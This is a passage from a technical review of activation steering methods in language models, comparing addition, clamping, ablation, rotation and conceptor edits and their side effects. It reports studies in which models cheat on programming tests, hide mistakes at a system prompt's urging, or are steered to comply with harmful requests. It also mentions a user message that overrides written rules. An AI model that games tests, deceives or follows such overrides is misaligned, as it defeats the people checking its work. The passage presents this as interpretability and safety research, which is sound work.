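| Trained vector, add 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Rules vector, floor at 5 | 22% | 50% | 82% |
| Rules vector, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
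| Rules vector, add 8 | 3% | 80% | 72% |

Addition and caps could both nearly eliminate cheating, while floors had much less effect. But the settings were not matched in strength. Adding 8 always shifts the projection by 8, whereas a floor at 16.5 shifts it by only 4.5 when it is already 12. A higher floor might have worked as well as addition.

No edit clearly damaged the model's programming ability. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the unedited solve rate ran from 65 to 83 per cent, and the intervals for every other setting overlapped it. But with only 60 runs, the test could easily miss a drop of ten percentage points. The lowest solve rates, 63 and 65 per cent, came from caps with the trained vector, contrary to what one would expect if caps were always gentler.

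Meek and colleagues expected caps to have an advantage because they make smaller changes to fewer tokens. They replayed five runs per setting and measured the average change per token, relative to how much the unsteered activations vary along the direction, counting tokens that a cap left unchanged as zero. They then plotted cheating and solve rates against this average for addition and caps, which is the closest any of these studies comes to matching strengths. They report that caps disturb the activations less than addition does, but on these tasks the solve rate with caps was not visibly better.

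Some of the gain in honest submissions could also come from the model giving up sooner on an impossible task, because a run that never submitted anything did not count as honest. The team found that the difference-of-averages direction partly overlaps with a direction for finishing a stretch of reasoning and taking the next action, so steering away from cheating also makes the model readier to finish and submit.

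A test outside programming showed more of the side effects. It used 309 prompts that invite cheating, with steering strengths chosen on 91 others. A second language model judged whether each answer cheated and whether it was degenerate, meaning broken or unusable. The trained vectors in this test come from a second version that promotes only refusals to cheat.

| Edit | Cheated | Honest and complete | Degenerate |
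|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Trained vector, cap at −15 | 23% | 74% | 3% |
| Trained vector, cap at −25 | 18% | 74% | 8% |
| Trained vector, add 24 | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| Trained vector, add 28 | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| Rules vector, floor at 40 | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| Rules vector, add 24 | 27% | 71% | 3% |

At a similar rate of degenerate answers, addition reduced cheating to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the cap. The confidence intervals overlap slightly. The two vectors also came from separate training runs, so differences between them may explain part of the gap. Stronger settings of both edits produced more degenerate answers.

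The team also added the difference-of-averages direction, which was taken from programming, while the model wrote short stories in which a character faces an awkward question. Pushing towards cheating made the characters lie more often, and pushing away made them lie somewhat less. The team ran this test only with addition, so it is unknown whether a cap would also have changed the stories.

For comparison, putting the written rules in the prompt reduced cheating to 2 per cent and left the solve rate at 77 per cent. Most of the benefit disappeared when the user's message told the model to disregard any rule that stopped it passing the tests.

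### Fixed and proportional pushes in AUSteer

The size of a push can also grow with the current activation. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, present a method called AUSteer that changes single entries of a layer's internal vectors, at most 100 in the whole model. For an entry with the value x, the edit is

x ← x + γx

Setting γ = 0.5 multiplies every activation by 1.5, and γ = −1 would deactivate the entry. This kind of amplification adds nothing when the entry is inactive and a large amount when it is strongly active. Deactivation depends on the current value in the same way, but with the opposite sign.

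To choose the entries, the team compared pairs of good and bad answers and looked for entries that were consistently higher or lower on the good ones. The more consistent an entry was, the larger its γ. The team chose the overall strength and the number of entries by searching over settings.

They then replaced parts of the method one at a time on Gemma 2 9B. The table shows average accuracy over five tests of common sense and arithmetic.

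| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 78.2% |
| Full method, with proportional pushes | 84.0% |
| Same γ for every entry | 83.0% |
| Fixed push, equal to the average difference between good and bad answers | 82.1% |
| Proportional pushes on random entries | 79.1% |

Steering with proportional pushes raised accuracy by 5.8 points, 1.9 more than with fixed pushes, so fixed pushes still delivered about two-thirds of the benefit. The choice of entries mattered more, because proportional pushes on random entries gained less than one point. A push that varied with the activations also worked well in the small Qwen edit that ZhiW studied, but here the target was accuracy itself. The test shows that a proportional push can improve the intended effect, but it provides little evidence about damage elsewhere.

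Feng and colleagues also found that promoting useful entries consistently worked better than suppressing unhelpful ones. But suppression can be better for output quality. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* reports that amplifying selected neurons degraded the model's output and deactivating them did not.

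## Why the side effects differ

Addition, clamping and deactivation are all cases of one formula:

p′ = (1 − b)p + s

Here b is the share of the current value that the edit removes, and s is the amount it adds. Addition removes nothing, so b = 0. Clamping removes the whole value and adds the clamp value c, so b = 1 and s = c. Deactivation removes the whole value and adds nothing, so b = 1 and s = 0.

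The value changes by p′ − p = s − bp, which is also the size of the push if the direction has length one. Suppose p has mean μ and variance σ² over the tokens of a text. The change then has mean s − bμ and variance b²σ². The average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

average squared push = (s − bμ)² + b²σ²

surviving variance = (1 − b)²σ²

The term (s − bμ)² comes from the shift that all tokens share. The term b²σ² comes from the part of the push that varies between tokens, because an edit that overwrites a value must cancel whatever value each token had. The surviving variance is what remains of the differences between tokens, and so of the information later layers can read from this value. Addition keeps all of the original variance, while clamping and deactivation keep none. A clamp's average squared push is smallest when c = μ (mean ablation), where it is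 still σ².

An SAE feature that is active on 1 per cent of tokens, always at 4, has a mean of 0.04 and a variance of about 0.158. Clamping it at 8 gives an average squared push of (8 − 0.04)² + 0.158 = 63.52, so the root-mean-square push is 7.97.

| Edit | Push on the 99% | Push on the 1% | Root-mean-square push | Surviving variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of 8 | +8 | +8 | 8 | 0.158 |
| Clamping to 8 | +8 | +4 | 7.97 | 0 |
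| Deactivation | 0 | −4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Addition and clamping make the same edit on 99 of every 100 tokens, so any difference in how they damage the text must begin on the remaining tokens, where the concept is present. Those tokens become more common once steering works. If the feature activates on its own on half of all tokens, the clamp's root-mean-square push falls to 6.3, while addition's stays at 8.

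Because the feature is sparse, deactivation leaves 99 per cent of tokens alone, and its push is a twentieth the size of the push from addition or clamping. Other edits that set something to zero can be larger. Suppose the projection onto some direction has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. Adding 8 gives a root-mean-square push of 8, and clamping to 18 gives 8.9. Ablating the direction, which sets the projection to zero, gives 10.8, the largest of the three.

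The formula gives the size of the change an edit makes to the activations, but not how much harm that change does. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the harm, and these predict different results for addition, clamping and neuron deactivation.

### Activations outside their normal range

In training, a model's later layers receive only activations that its earlier layers produced. Researchers often describe these activations as lying on a manifold, a curved surface that takes up a small part of the activation space. A steered activation may lie off this surface, where nothing in training ensured that the later layers would work properly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds a theory of addition on this idea, with a "validity" factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the coefficient moves away from zero in either direction. This shrinkage is an assumption, and a fall in capability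 from some other cause would fit the theory equally well.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) provides more direct evidence. A model's activations for number distributions with means between 300 and 700 formed a curve. Pushing the activations in a straight line between two parts of the curve gave next-token predictions far outside those distributions, while moving them along the curve kept the predictions much closer to the target.

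If steering causes side effects by moving activations away from natural ones, moving them back should help. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a second model that has learned what natural activations look like. Researchers added an SAE feature's vector to the activations of Llama 8B, then used this model to move the result back towards a natural activation. The steering vector often needed to be at least as long as the activation itself, so there was a large change to correct. The correction improved the trade-off between expressing the concept and staying fluent, so it did more than weaken the steering. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), safeguards that keep activations close to their natural distribution also made text more fluent than the same steering without them.

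*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) changes the model itself. Each layer keeps only the strongest entries of a sparse code, so it can drop stray parts of a push. The concept score peaked at about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary model, and fluency fell more slowly as the strength increased. But dropping weak entries would also remove faint traces of other concepts that the push introduced, so the result could support the concept-overlap explanation as easily as the manifold one.

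For the sparse feature above, addition produces the most extreme values. It raises the feature to 12 on tokens where it was already at its usual maximum of 4, while clamping sets it to 8 everywhere and deactivation keeps it between 0 and 4. This account therefore predicts that addition does the most damage in text that is already about the concept, and that deactivation does the least. Clamping at 4 keeps the feature's own value within its usual range, but the baseball feature at full strength on a comma is still an unusual combination. These experiments corrected or redirected a steering push, and none of them checked whether clamping takes activations less far from the manifold than addition does.

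Unusual values can't fully explain the side effects, because ordinary values do damage too. When Haider and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of the entries in a Llama layer with averages from real text, perplexity more than doubled. Lost variation seems the likelier cause in that case. The formula predicts this loss for any edit with b = 1 if the original values varied a lot.

### Length and angle

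Adding a vector to an activation changes both the activation's length and its direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated these two changes in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered at a layer three-quarters of the way through each model, towards truthfulness, positive sentiment or non-toxic text.

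The concept information is in the angle of the activations rather than their length. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a simple classifier recognised the sentiment of short film reviews 92.5 per cent of the time from the full activations. Its accuracy was 92.4 per cent after every activation was rescaled to length one, and 53.4 per cent, close to chance, from the length alone. The other models and concepts showed the same pattern.

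They then compared six edits that all use the same direction v:

- **Ordinary addition** adds the same αv to every token.
- **Rescaled addition** does the same, then restores each vector's original length.
- **A fixed turn** rotates every vector towards v by the same angle and keeps its length.
- **Matched addition** chooses α separately for each token, so that the cosine between the vector and v reaches a target γ.
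- **Rotation** turns each vector until its cosine reaches γ and keeps its length.
- **Stretched rotation** does the same, then multiplies the length by β, between 0.9 and 1.2.

For a vector of length r whose cosine with v is c, matched addition needs

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

With r = 100, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, α is 87.5. The table shows what the last three edits do to this vector. The three resulting vectors point in exactly the same direction.

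| Edit | Part along v | Part at right angles | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Matched addition | 97.5 | 99.5 | 139 |
| Rotation | 70 | 71.4 | 100 |
| Stretched rotation, β = 1.2 | 84 | 85.7 | 120 |

At low strengths, matched addition and rotation did about equally well. At high strengths, rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did and lowered MMLU accuracy further. At γ = 0.7, changing only the rotated vector's length, by a factor of β = 1.2, cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and moved scores on the steered concept by at most about 2.5 points. This β was the best setting in every one of these comparisons, but it was also the largest value tested, so the best length may be greater.

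The model rescales each vector before passing it to a layer, so the next layer gets practically the same input from all three edits in the table. This is hard to reconcile with Aparin and Gaintseva's suggestion that a longer vector has more room for everything besides the steered concept. Length does affect how much the later layers' own contributions count, since adding a vector of length 20 turns a vector of length 139 less than it turns one of length 100. Perhaps a longer vector helps because the later layers, working from a disturbed input, can then change it less.

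Restoring the original length after ordinary addition, however, left perplexity and task scores about the same, even though the rescaled and unrescaled edits also differ only in length. The first token may be part of the reason. In Llama and Qwen models, its vector is far longer than the others, so ordinary addition turns it less. For example, adding 87.5 to a vector of length 1,000 would raise its cosine with the steering direction from 0.1 to only 0.19, whereas matched addition and rotation turn the first token as far as every other token. Keeping the original length doesn't always prevent side effects either, because the fixed turn keeps it and still raised perplexity far more than rescaled addition did at high strengths.

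Aparin and Gaintseva set the strength of ordinary addition so that the average cosine matched the target, but individual tokens varied widely around it. For a vector that starts at a cosine of 0.1, adding 87.5 along the steering direction raises the cosine to 0.88 if the vector's length is 50, but only to 0.48 if its length is 200. Matched addition avoids this spread by setting each token's cosine to a chosen value, which makes it a clamp on the angle. It gave one of the best trade-offs between control and perplexity at high strengths. Addition had beaten clamping in AxBench, but the clamp there was on an SAE feature.

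Directional ablation barely changes the length of the activation vector. Removing a direction with a cosine of 0.3 shortens the vector by about 5 per cent, and deactivating an SAE feature that is already inactive doesn't shorten it. If changing the length causes damage, it should do so mainly with strong additions and high clamps. Aparin and Gaintseva tested neither ablation nor a clamp on the projection.

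### Overlap with other concepts

When concepts are in superposition, their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference, in which a readout along one concept's direction also picks up other active concepts whose directions overlap with it. Models can tolerate this because most concepts are absent most of the time, and a nonlinear readout can ignore interference that is small and rare.

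Steering may break both conditions. Suppose each readout responds only to values above 1, and the baseball direction has an overlap of 0.1 with many others. Adding 8 units of baseball adds 0.8 to each of them, which has no effect, but adding 12 units adds 1.2 and triggers all their readouts at once. This might be why many models tolerate steering up to some strength and then deteriorate quickly.

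In an extreme case, two concepts share a single dimension. Shi and colleagues note that a readout that sets negative values to zero can recover both almost perfectly if they are rare enough, whereas a linear readout leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained. The two concepts can be stored with opposite signs, as in the table's invented example, where positive values represent baseball and negative values represent opera.

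| Edit | Neither, at 0 | Baseball, at 4 | Opera, at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 8 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Clamp the projection to 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ablate the direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deactivate a unit that detects only baseball | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Both ways of promoting baseball also remove opera, as does ablating the direction. Only deactivating the unit preserves opera, and it does so only because the unit responds differently to baseball and opera.

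With less extreme overlaps, it is possible to calculate the average interference. A push of size k along v changes the projection onto another direction f by k(f · v). Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, square this change and average it over the other concepts' directions. If h is the original activation and x the steered one, the result is

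collateral damage = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

The matrix Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nguyen and colleagues work with vectors of length one, but the algebra doesn't depend on that. For an edit along v, it combines with the formula at the start of this section:

average damage = vᵀΣv × [(s − bμ)² + b²σ²]

The first factor depends only on the direction, and the second depends only on the edit. Two edits along the same direction with the same average squared push should therefore cause the same average interference. In the sparse example, addition and clamping would cause almost equal interference, and deactivation would cause 1/400 as much. Overlap therefore explains well why deactivating a sparse feature has mild side effects, but it gives no reason to choose between clamping and addition unless their pushes differ in size.

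Nobody can list all of a model's concepts, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from the model's activations on ordinary text. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between the damage measure and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But the measure grows with the strength of steering, so the length of the change to the activations alone might correlate with accuracy nearly as well.

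A better test is whether using Σ improves the steering. COAST uses Σ to look for the activation that reaches a chosen cosine with v while doing the least damage. Plain rotation to that cosine would be the best choice if disturbing any direction did equal damage. COAST steered more successfully than rotation and still preserved the model's performance, so the geometry of the other concepts evidently matters. It was also up to 20 per cent more accurate than addition at the same attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the steered model complies with.

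A simple version of the out-of-range account predicts that a push does the most harm in directions where activations hardly vary, whereas the overlap account predicts the most harm where they vary a lot, because other concepts use those directions. Aparin and Gaintseva started from a rotated vector and tilted the part at right angles to v, keeping the length and the cosine with v unchanged. Perplexity rose least when they tilted it in random directions and most when they tilted it in the directions of greatest variation. This favours the overlap account, though only for strongly steered activations at one layer.

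In *Steering Clear*, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024) varied the number of features per dimension in a small artificial classification task. Fixed steering vectors did worse as this crowding increased. More flexible edits, including ones that use projections of the current activation, did worse only when there was too little data to train them, and in that case fixed vectors usually outperformed them. Krasheninnikov and Krueger say that their setup doesn't model superposition, and they tested no language models. The result shows that crowding can hurt fixed vectors, but it doesn't show that interference is the reason.

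The algebra also assumes that the effects of different directions add up, which isn't always true. Hewitt built two vectors that each steer for their own task, but whose sum steers for a task unrelated to either.

### Feedback during generation

A steered model's output becomes part of its input. Once the model has written about baseball, the baseball feature activates even without steering, so the edit then acts on a higher value.

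A toy calculation shows how differently the edits respond. Suppose that a fraction g of the feature's edited value on one token comes back on the next, through the text. The value then settles at

p′ = s / (1 − (1 − b)g)

With g = 0.5, adding 8 at every token gives activations of 8, 12, 14 and 15 on the first four tokens, and the activation approaches 16. With g = 0.9, it approaches 80. Clamping at 8 gives 8 on every token, because b = 1 removes whatever the text has contributed. A real feature would level off sooner under addition, because there is a limit to how much a text can be about baseball.

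If this account is right, the effect of addition should escalate during a reply, so long replies should suffer more than short ones. Clamping should push steadily towards the topic, which can still make the output tediously fixed on it. A floor stops acting once the text alone keeps the value above it. The effect of deactivation should fade as the concept disappears from the text and leaves less to remove, unless self-repair restores some of the concept.

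Louapre suspected this kind of overshoot in the Eiffel Tower experiment. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, provide better evidence. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt telling it to hide a mistake, such as a security hole it had missed in a code review, and steered it back towards honesty. In a second set of tests, the prompt made the model dismissive and they steered it towards compassion. They compared addition with two edits that act only if p is below a threshold τ, which a classifier places between good and bad behaviour:

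Target: p′ = t

Mirror: p′ = p + 2a(τ − p)

The target edit is a clamp that leaves acceptable tokens unchanged. The mirror edit, with a = 1, reflects the value to the other side of the threshold. If τ is 4, a token at 1 moves to 7 and a token at 3 moves to 5. In the common formula, the mirror edit has b = 2 and s = 2τ. It multiplies the variance of the edited tokens by (1 − 2)² = 1, so their variance stays the same, but their order is reversed.

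At their best settings, all three edits worked on single replies, with honesty scores of roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 and similar coherence. They differed more in conversations of five or ten turns. Addition led to heavy repetition, within a reply and from one reply to the next, while the two selective edits produced much less and still kept the model honest or compassionate. Addition also reduced scores on general tests, including MMLU, the most. The mirror edit did the least harm, and the target edit did only slightly more, except when steering Llama towards honesty.

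The feedback account predicts this result, but the selective edits also steer fewer tokens, and less steering overall could reduce repetition without any feedback. A cleaner test would track the projection onto the steering direction as the reply gets longer. If there is feedback, the projection should rise under addition, and rise less when the steered model reads a fixed text instead of its own output.

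*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) reports that steering with a constant coefficient made the output repetitive, and that starting with a high coefficient and then reducing it eased the problem. This makes sense if the first few sentences are enough to keep the text on topic. However, the total amount of steering is smaller here too, which may explain the improvement.

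### A push that counteracts loops

Feedback can also be the problem that steering fixes. For example, GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that kept repeating itself. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing 0.016 per cent of the weights raised accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent and cut the share of answers that ran into the length limit from 93 to 33 per cent.

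Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out the arithmetic. Astra found a direction u along which activations move when the model loops. It then changed each chosen neuron's output vector, w:

w ← w − α(u · w)u

If q is the total that these neurons write along u for a given token, the edit changes it to (1 − α)q. This is the common formula with b = α and s = 0, applied to q instead of the whole projection. Setting α = 1 removes the neurons' contribution to looping. Setting α = 6 reverses that contribution and makes it five times as large, so its variance is 25 times the original.

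| Edit at layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on training problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

Removal alone brought much of the gain, and reversal added to it. The random direction did little, so the improvement didn't come simply from disturbing the model. Unlike a constant push, this one is strong while the neurons are writing towards a loop and weak when they aren't, so it opposes the feedback and fades when the loop ends.

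Barry made this aim explicit by looking for the smallest set of changes that would push looping tokens by at least a certain amount while barely pushing productive ones. With eight neurons per layer instead of 64, his edit matched Astra's on MATH-500, at 51.7 per cent compared with 50.9.

There was no obvious damage elsewhere. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 21 to 62 per cent. But looping had also lowered the original score, so a gain this large could hide some harm.

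It is less clear whether the dependence on current activations was essential. ZhiW's gain from the trained sensing vector suggests that it was, but Barry reports that a steering vector does the same job.

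## How consistent each method is across concepts and prompts

An edit can be consistent in three ways. The same strength can work for many concepts, so researchers don't have to tune it for each one. The same strength can work for one concept on any prompt. The side effects can also fall on the same behaviours each time, so researchers know what to check. An edit can be consistent in one of these ways but not another. For example, a baseball vector might work at one coefficient on every prompt but harm arithmetic in one model and politeness in another.

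### One strength for many concepts

Activations are longer in some layers than in others, so it seems sensible to tie the strength of a push to the size of the residual stream. The largest test of such a rule is the Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, from October 2026. To push a neuron with output vector w, its makers added cw to the residual stream, with

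c = ± α × r / ‖w‖

Here r is the median length of the residual stream vector after that layer, over all the prompt's tokens except the first, so every push within a layer has the same length. If a reply was incoherent at α = 1.25, it was retried at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5.

Of the 884,736 final replies, two for each neuron, 34,220 came from a persona other than an AI and 35,074 were off topic. Including retries, there were 1,891,603 replies. Each push could be retried at most three times, so at least 38 per cent of the pushes failed at the starting strength. Pushes of equal length therefore had different effects, even within one model.

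Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tested concepts more systematically. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts on the same 50 prompts, using addition at up to 45 strengths. A language model sorted the 1.4 million replies into those that lacked the concept, those that succeeded, and those that no longer answered the prompt coherently. Success rose and then fell as the strength grew, but the range of useful strengths differed between concepts, both in where it lay and in how wide it was, and for some it was very narrow. With all concepts pooled, the success rate stayed low at every strength, averaging between 11 and 23 per cent depending on the model and the type of vector.

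Steering also succeeded less often for surface features such as emojis or capital letters (7 to 15 per cent of replies) than for personas and topics (13 to 27 per cent). Coefficients didn't carry over between types of vector. In two of the models, vectors from a trained classifier needed coefficients about 20 times as large as difference-of-averages vectors did, probably because the vectors differ in length.

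The best layer also depends heavily on the concept, according to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026). *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) finds that the usable range of Contrastive Activation Addition depends on the behaviour, direction, layer and model. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which steers models between languages, a coefficient of 1 was enough at early layers of a Llama model, while the best coefficient around layer 20 was 5. Strong steering at early layers badly damaged the text.

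### Predicting the strength a feature needs

Even for a single behaviour, some features need a much larger coefficient than others. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest coefficient at which adding an SAE feature's decoder vector raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They tested 100 features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, all of them more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. A coefficient of 2 was enough for 23 features, while 39 needed 3, 25 needed 5 and one needed 10. The other 12 did not produce the 10-point increase even at 20.

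They then tried to predict the required strength without running the model. For each feature, they found the 50 decoder vectors closest to its own and averaged their cosine similarities to it. In three of the four models, features with higher averages tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between this average and the required strength was −0.546 in Gemma 2 9B, the strongest result, and −0.288 at the same layer of the 2B model. It was about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and close to zero in Qwen3-8B among the features that reached the threshold.

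Overlap between features probably explains the link. Adding a feature's vector also pushes activations along its neighbours' directions, which helps if the neighbours also promote refusal. The neighbours of easily steered features were closer to the average direction of the refusal-related features (mean cosine 0.129) than the neighbours of hard-to-steer features were (0.038).

These correlations can help someone decide which features to try first, but not which coefficient to use, because a regression on the same measurements explained almost none of the variation in required strength. The keyword search used to count refusals missed over 40 per cent of them, which adds noise. Khan and colleagues tested only refusal, so their result may not hold for other concepts.

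They also had trouble with scaling. Their coefficients produced stronger steering where activations had larger norms, and the norms were about 2.5 times as large at layer 24 of the 2B model as at layer 22. At layer 24, the steered text mostly became incoherent.

### Clamp values and a replication that found steering fragile

Anthropic's study of social bias found the same safe range of steering factors for all 29 of its features, which seems to support giving clamp values as multiples of a feature's maximum activation. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that this range shows only where the model keeps its abilities. The model would also keep them if the steered feature hardly affected it.

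In January 2026, researchers reported an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's feature steering on Llama 3.1 8B. They obtained the basic effect easily. Steering with a coffee feature at a coefficient of 2 changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. They used coefficients of 10 for a feature about sadness and 15 for one about hypothetical statements.

Small changes in steering strength could have odd results. With a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at 5, tea at 6, and faulty grammar at 8. A pigeon feature never produced a pigeon, and the model named the American robin at 2, 5 and 10 when asked for an example of a bird.

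Ronge and colleagues call their edit clamping, but they describe it as adding a multiple of the feature's output, which would do nothing where the feature is inactive. In their appendix they describe the coefficient as a multiplier on the feature's vector, which is addition. Their results fit addition better, because the sadness feature turned the opening "Summer is the time of the year where I" into a sorrowful text, although it was probably inactive on those words. The results are therefore weak evidence about clamping. They are also individual examples with one random seed, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

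### The same edit on different prompts

The persona library used only one prompt, "Who are you?", so a neuron that makes the model claim to be a virus in reply to that prompt may do something else in a conversation about cooking. Even on that prompt, strong pushes made the replies unstable. About a third changed when only the other prompts in the same processing batch were different, which should affect only rounding errors. When 580 clear personas were rerun in three batch arrangements, 536 (92 per cent) reproduced. Less clear personas may well be less stable.

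In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen applied the method to a model trained only on pre-1931 text. Breen concentrated on promising neurons and later layers, so the results show that the method works on another model but can't be used to compare how often personas appear.

Fan and colleagues tested many prompts and found that the useful range of strengths varied less between prompts than between concepts. A strength tuned for one concept should therefore carry over better to new prompts than to new concepts, though not perfectly. A classifier that compared steered and unsteered activations over the first six tokens predicted whether the steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.8 on concepts it was trained on and 0.7 on new ones.

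Duan's study of 300 SAE features in each of four models measures consistency more directly. Let Δᵢ be the change that an edit makes to the scores of all possible next tokens in context i, and let Δ̄ be the average change over all contexts. Then

stability = average over contexts of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

A stability of 1 means that the edit always moves the scores along the same line. The contexts included some where the feature was strongly active and some where it was inactive.

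Duan used addition to avoid the sign flips a clamp can cause, which matter for this kind of measure. Suppose a clamp raises a feature in three-quarters of contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, and the output changes in proportion. The signed cosine would be 1 in three-quarters of the contexts and −1 in the others, averaging 0.5, while addition would average 1. The main measure takes the absolute value of the cosine, so it would give both edits a 1 and would not show the clamp's reversals.

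Duan also measured collateral spread, the number of later features disturbed relative to the effect on the output, with a threshold of 0.05. A regression then predicted which features would steer cleanly, using properties such as how crowded the decoder vectors are and how strongly each vector directly affects the output. The table compares features predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy, using new texts.

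| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Spread, clean | Spread, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The predictions worked for both measures only in GPT-2. The differences in spread for Pythia and in stability for Gemma and Llama could be due to chance. Even the features predicted to be clean had a stability of only about 0.2 in the two larger models, so their effect in any one context had little in common with their average effect. All four models received a push of size 1.0 at a single token, and a different size might give different results.

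The best single predictor also changed from model to model. In GPT-2 it was crowding, with more crowded features disturbing more of the later features (correlation 0.466). Khan and colleagues found that crowded features need weaker pushes, so the features that are easiest to steer may also disturb the most later features at a fixed strength. This disadvantage might disappear at strengths that give the same effect, but neither study tested that.

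### Prompts that express opposite things

An edit may also have to work on texts that express opposite attitudes. In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen whichever attitude a text already had, for sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression in five models.

A conceptor is a filter that keeps the directions along which a set of activations varies a lot and shrinks the others. If the variance along one of its axes is r, the filter multiplies that part by

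g = r / (r + λ)

where λ sets how strict the filter is. With λ = 1, a variance of 9 gives g = 0.9 and a variance of 0.25 gives g = 0.2. Let C be the whole filter, m the average activation of the texts used to build it, and u the difference-of-averages direction. The study compared three kinds of edit:

- Addition: h ← h + Du
- Amplification: h ← h + tC(h − m)
- Filtering: h ← m + C(h − m), blended with the original activation

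In the common formula from the previous section, amplification has b = −tg along each axis, so it increases the differences between activations instead of removing them. Filtering without the blend has b = 1 − g. It leaves activations along the strongest axes almost unchanged and pulls those along the weak axes towards their average, much like a partial mean ablation of everything outside the concept.

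The researchers matched the average size of the change that addition and amplification made to the activations. They then used a fixed linear classifier to measure how strongly the edited activations of new sentences expressed each sentence's own side of the concept, such as positive or negative sentiment.

| Edit | First side | Opposite side | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | +0.294 | −0.294 | 0 of 30 settings |
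| Amplification along the difference of averages | +0.134 | +0.145 | 30 of 30 |
| Amplification with 20 conceptor directions | +0.030 | +0.032 | 30 of 30 |

Adding a fixed vector changes a linear classifier's score by the same amount on every input, so one side necessarily loses exactly what the other gains. This helps someone who wants more positive text whatever the prompt, and addition had by far the largest effect on the first side. Among the amplifiers, the conceptor was weaker than the single direction but more consistent, improving both sides in 112 of 120 separate tests, compared with 76 for the single direction.

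The ranking changed when the models wrote text. A judge compared each steered reply with an unsteered one to see which expressed the attitude in the prompt more strongly. Prompting won 74 per cent of comparisons, a filter with one direction won 50 per cent, the full conceptor filter 47 per cent, addition 13 per cent, and amplification along the difference of averages 12 per cent. The full filter's win rate varied from 33 per cent for right-leaning statements to 59 per cent for expressions of wellbeing.

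Addition may have been too weak in this test. It used the same vector for positive and negative sentiment, so a strong effect should have raised the win rate for one and lowered it for the other. Instead, the win rates were similar, at 16 per cent for positive sentiment and 13 per cent for negative. The judge looked only at the target attitude, so the win rates don't measure side effects.

### Whether side effects fall on the same behaviours

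Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how adding a direction for one behaviour affects others, using 67 behaviours and three models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric: steering towards A could change B even when steering towards B did not change A. Overlap between directions can't explain the asymmetry by itself, because the dot product of A and B is the same in either order. The size of the side effects depended mainly on which behaviour the researchers steered. The unsteered model's activations were much better than simple baselines at predicting whether another behaviour would increase or decrease.

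*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compares addition with directional ablation. It steers Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to answer more harmful requests, hallucinate less, or show less social bias, then measures changes across 17 datasets. Its measure of side effects, entanglement, is the root-mean-square change on all datasets outside the target area.

In all three models, social behaviours (such as flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation) and moral and political judgements changed the most, while scores on reasoning tests moved by less than 2 per cent. The largest average shifts were over 10 per cent in Llama and around 5 per cent in the other two models. A researcher who checks only reasoning benchmarks would miss most of these side effects.

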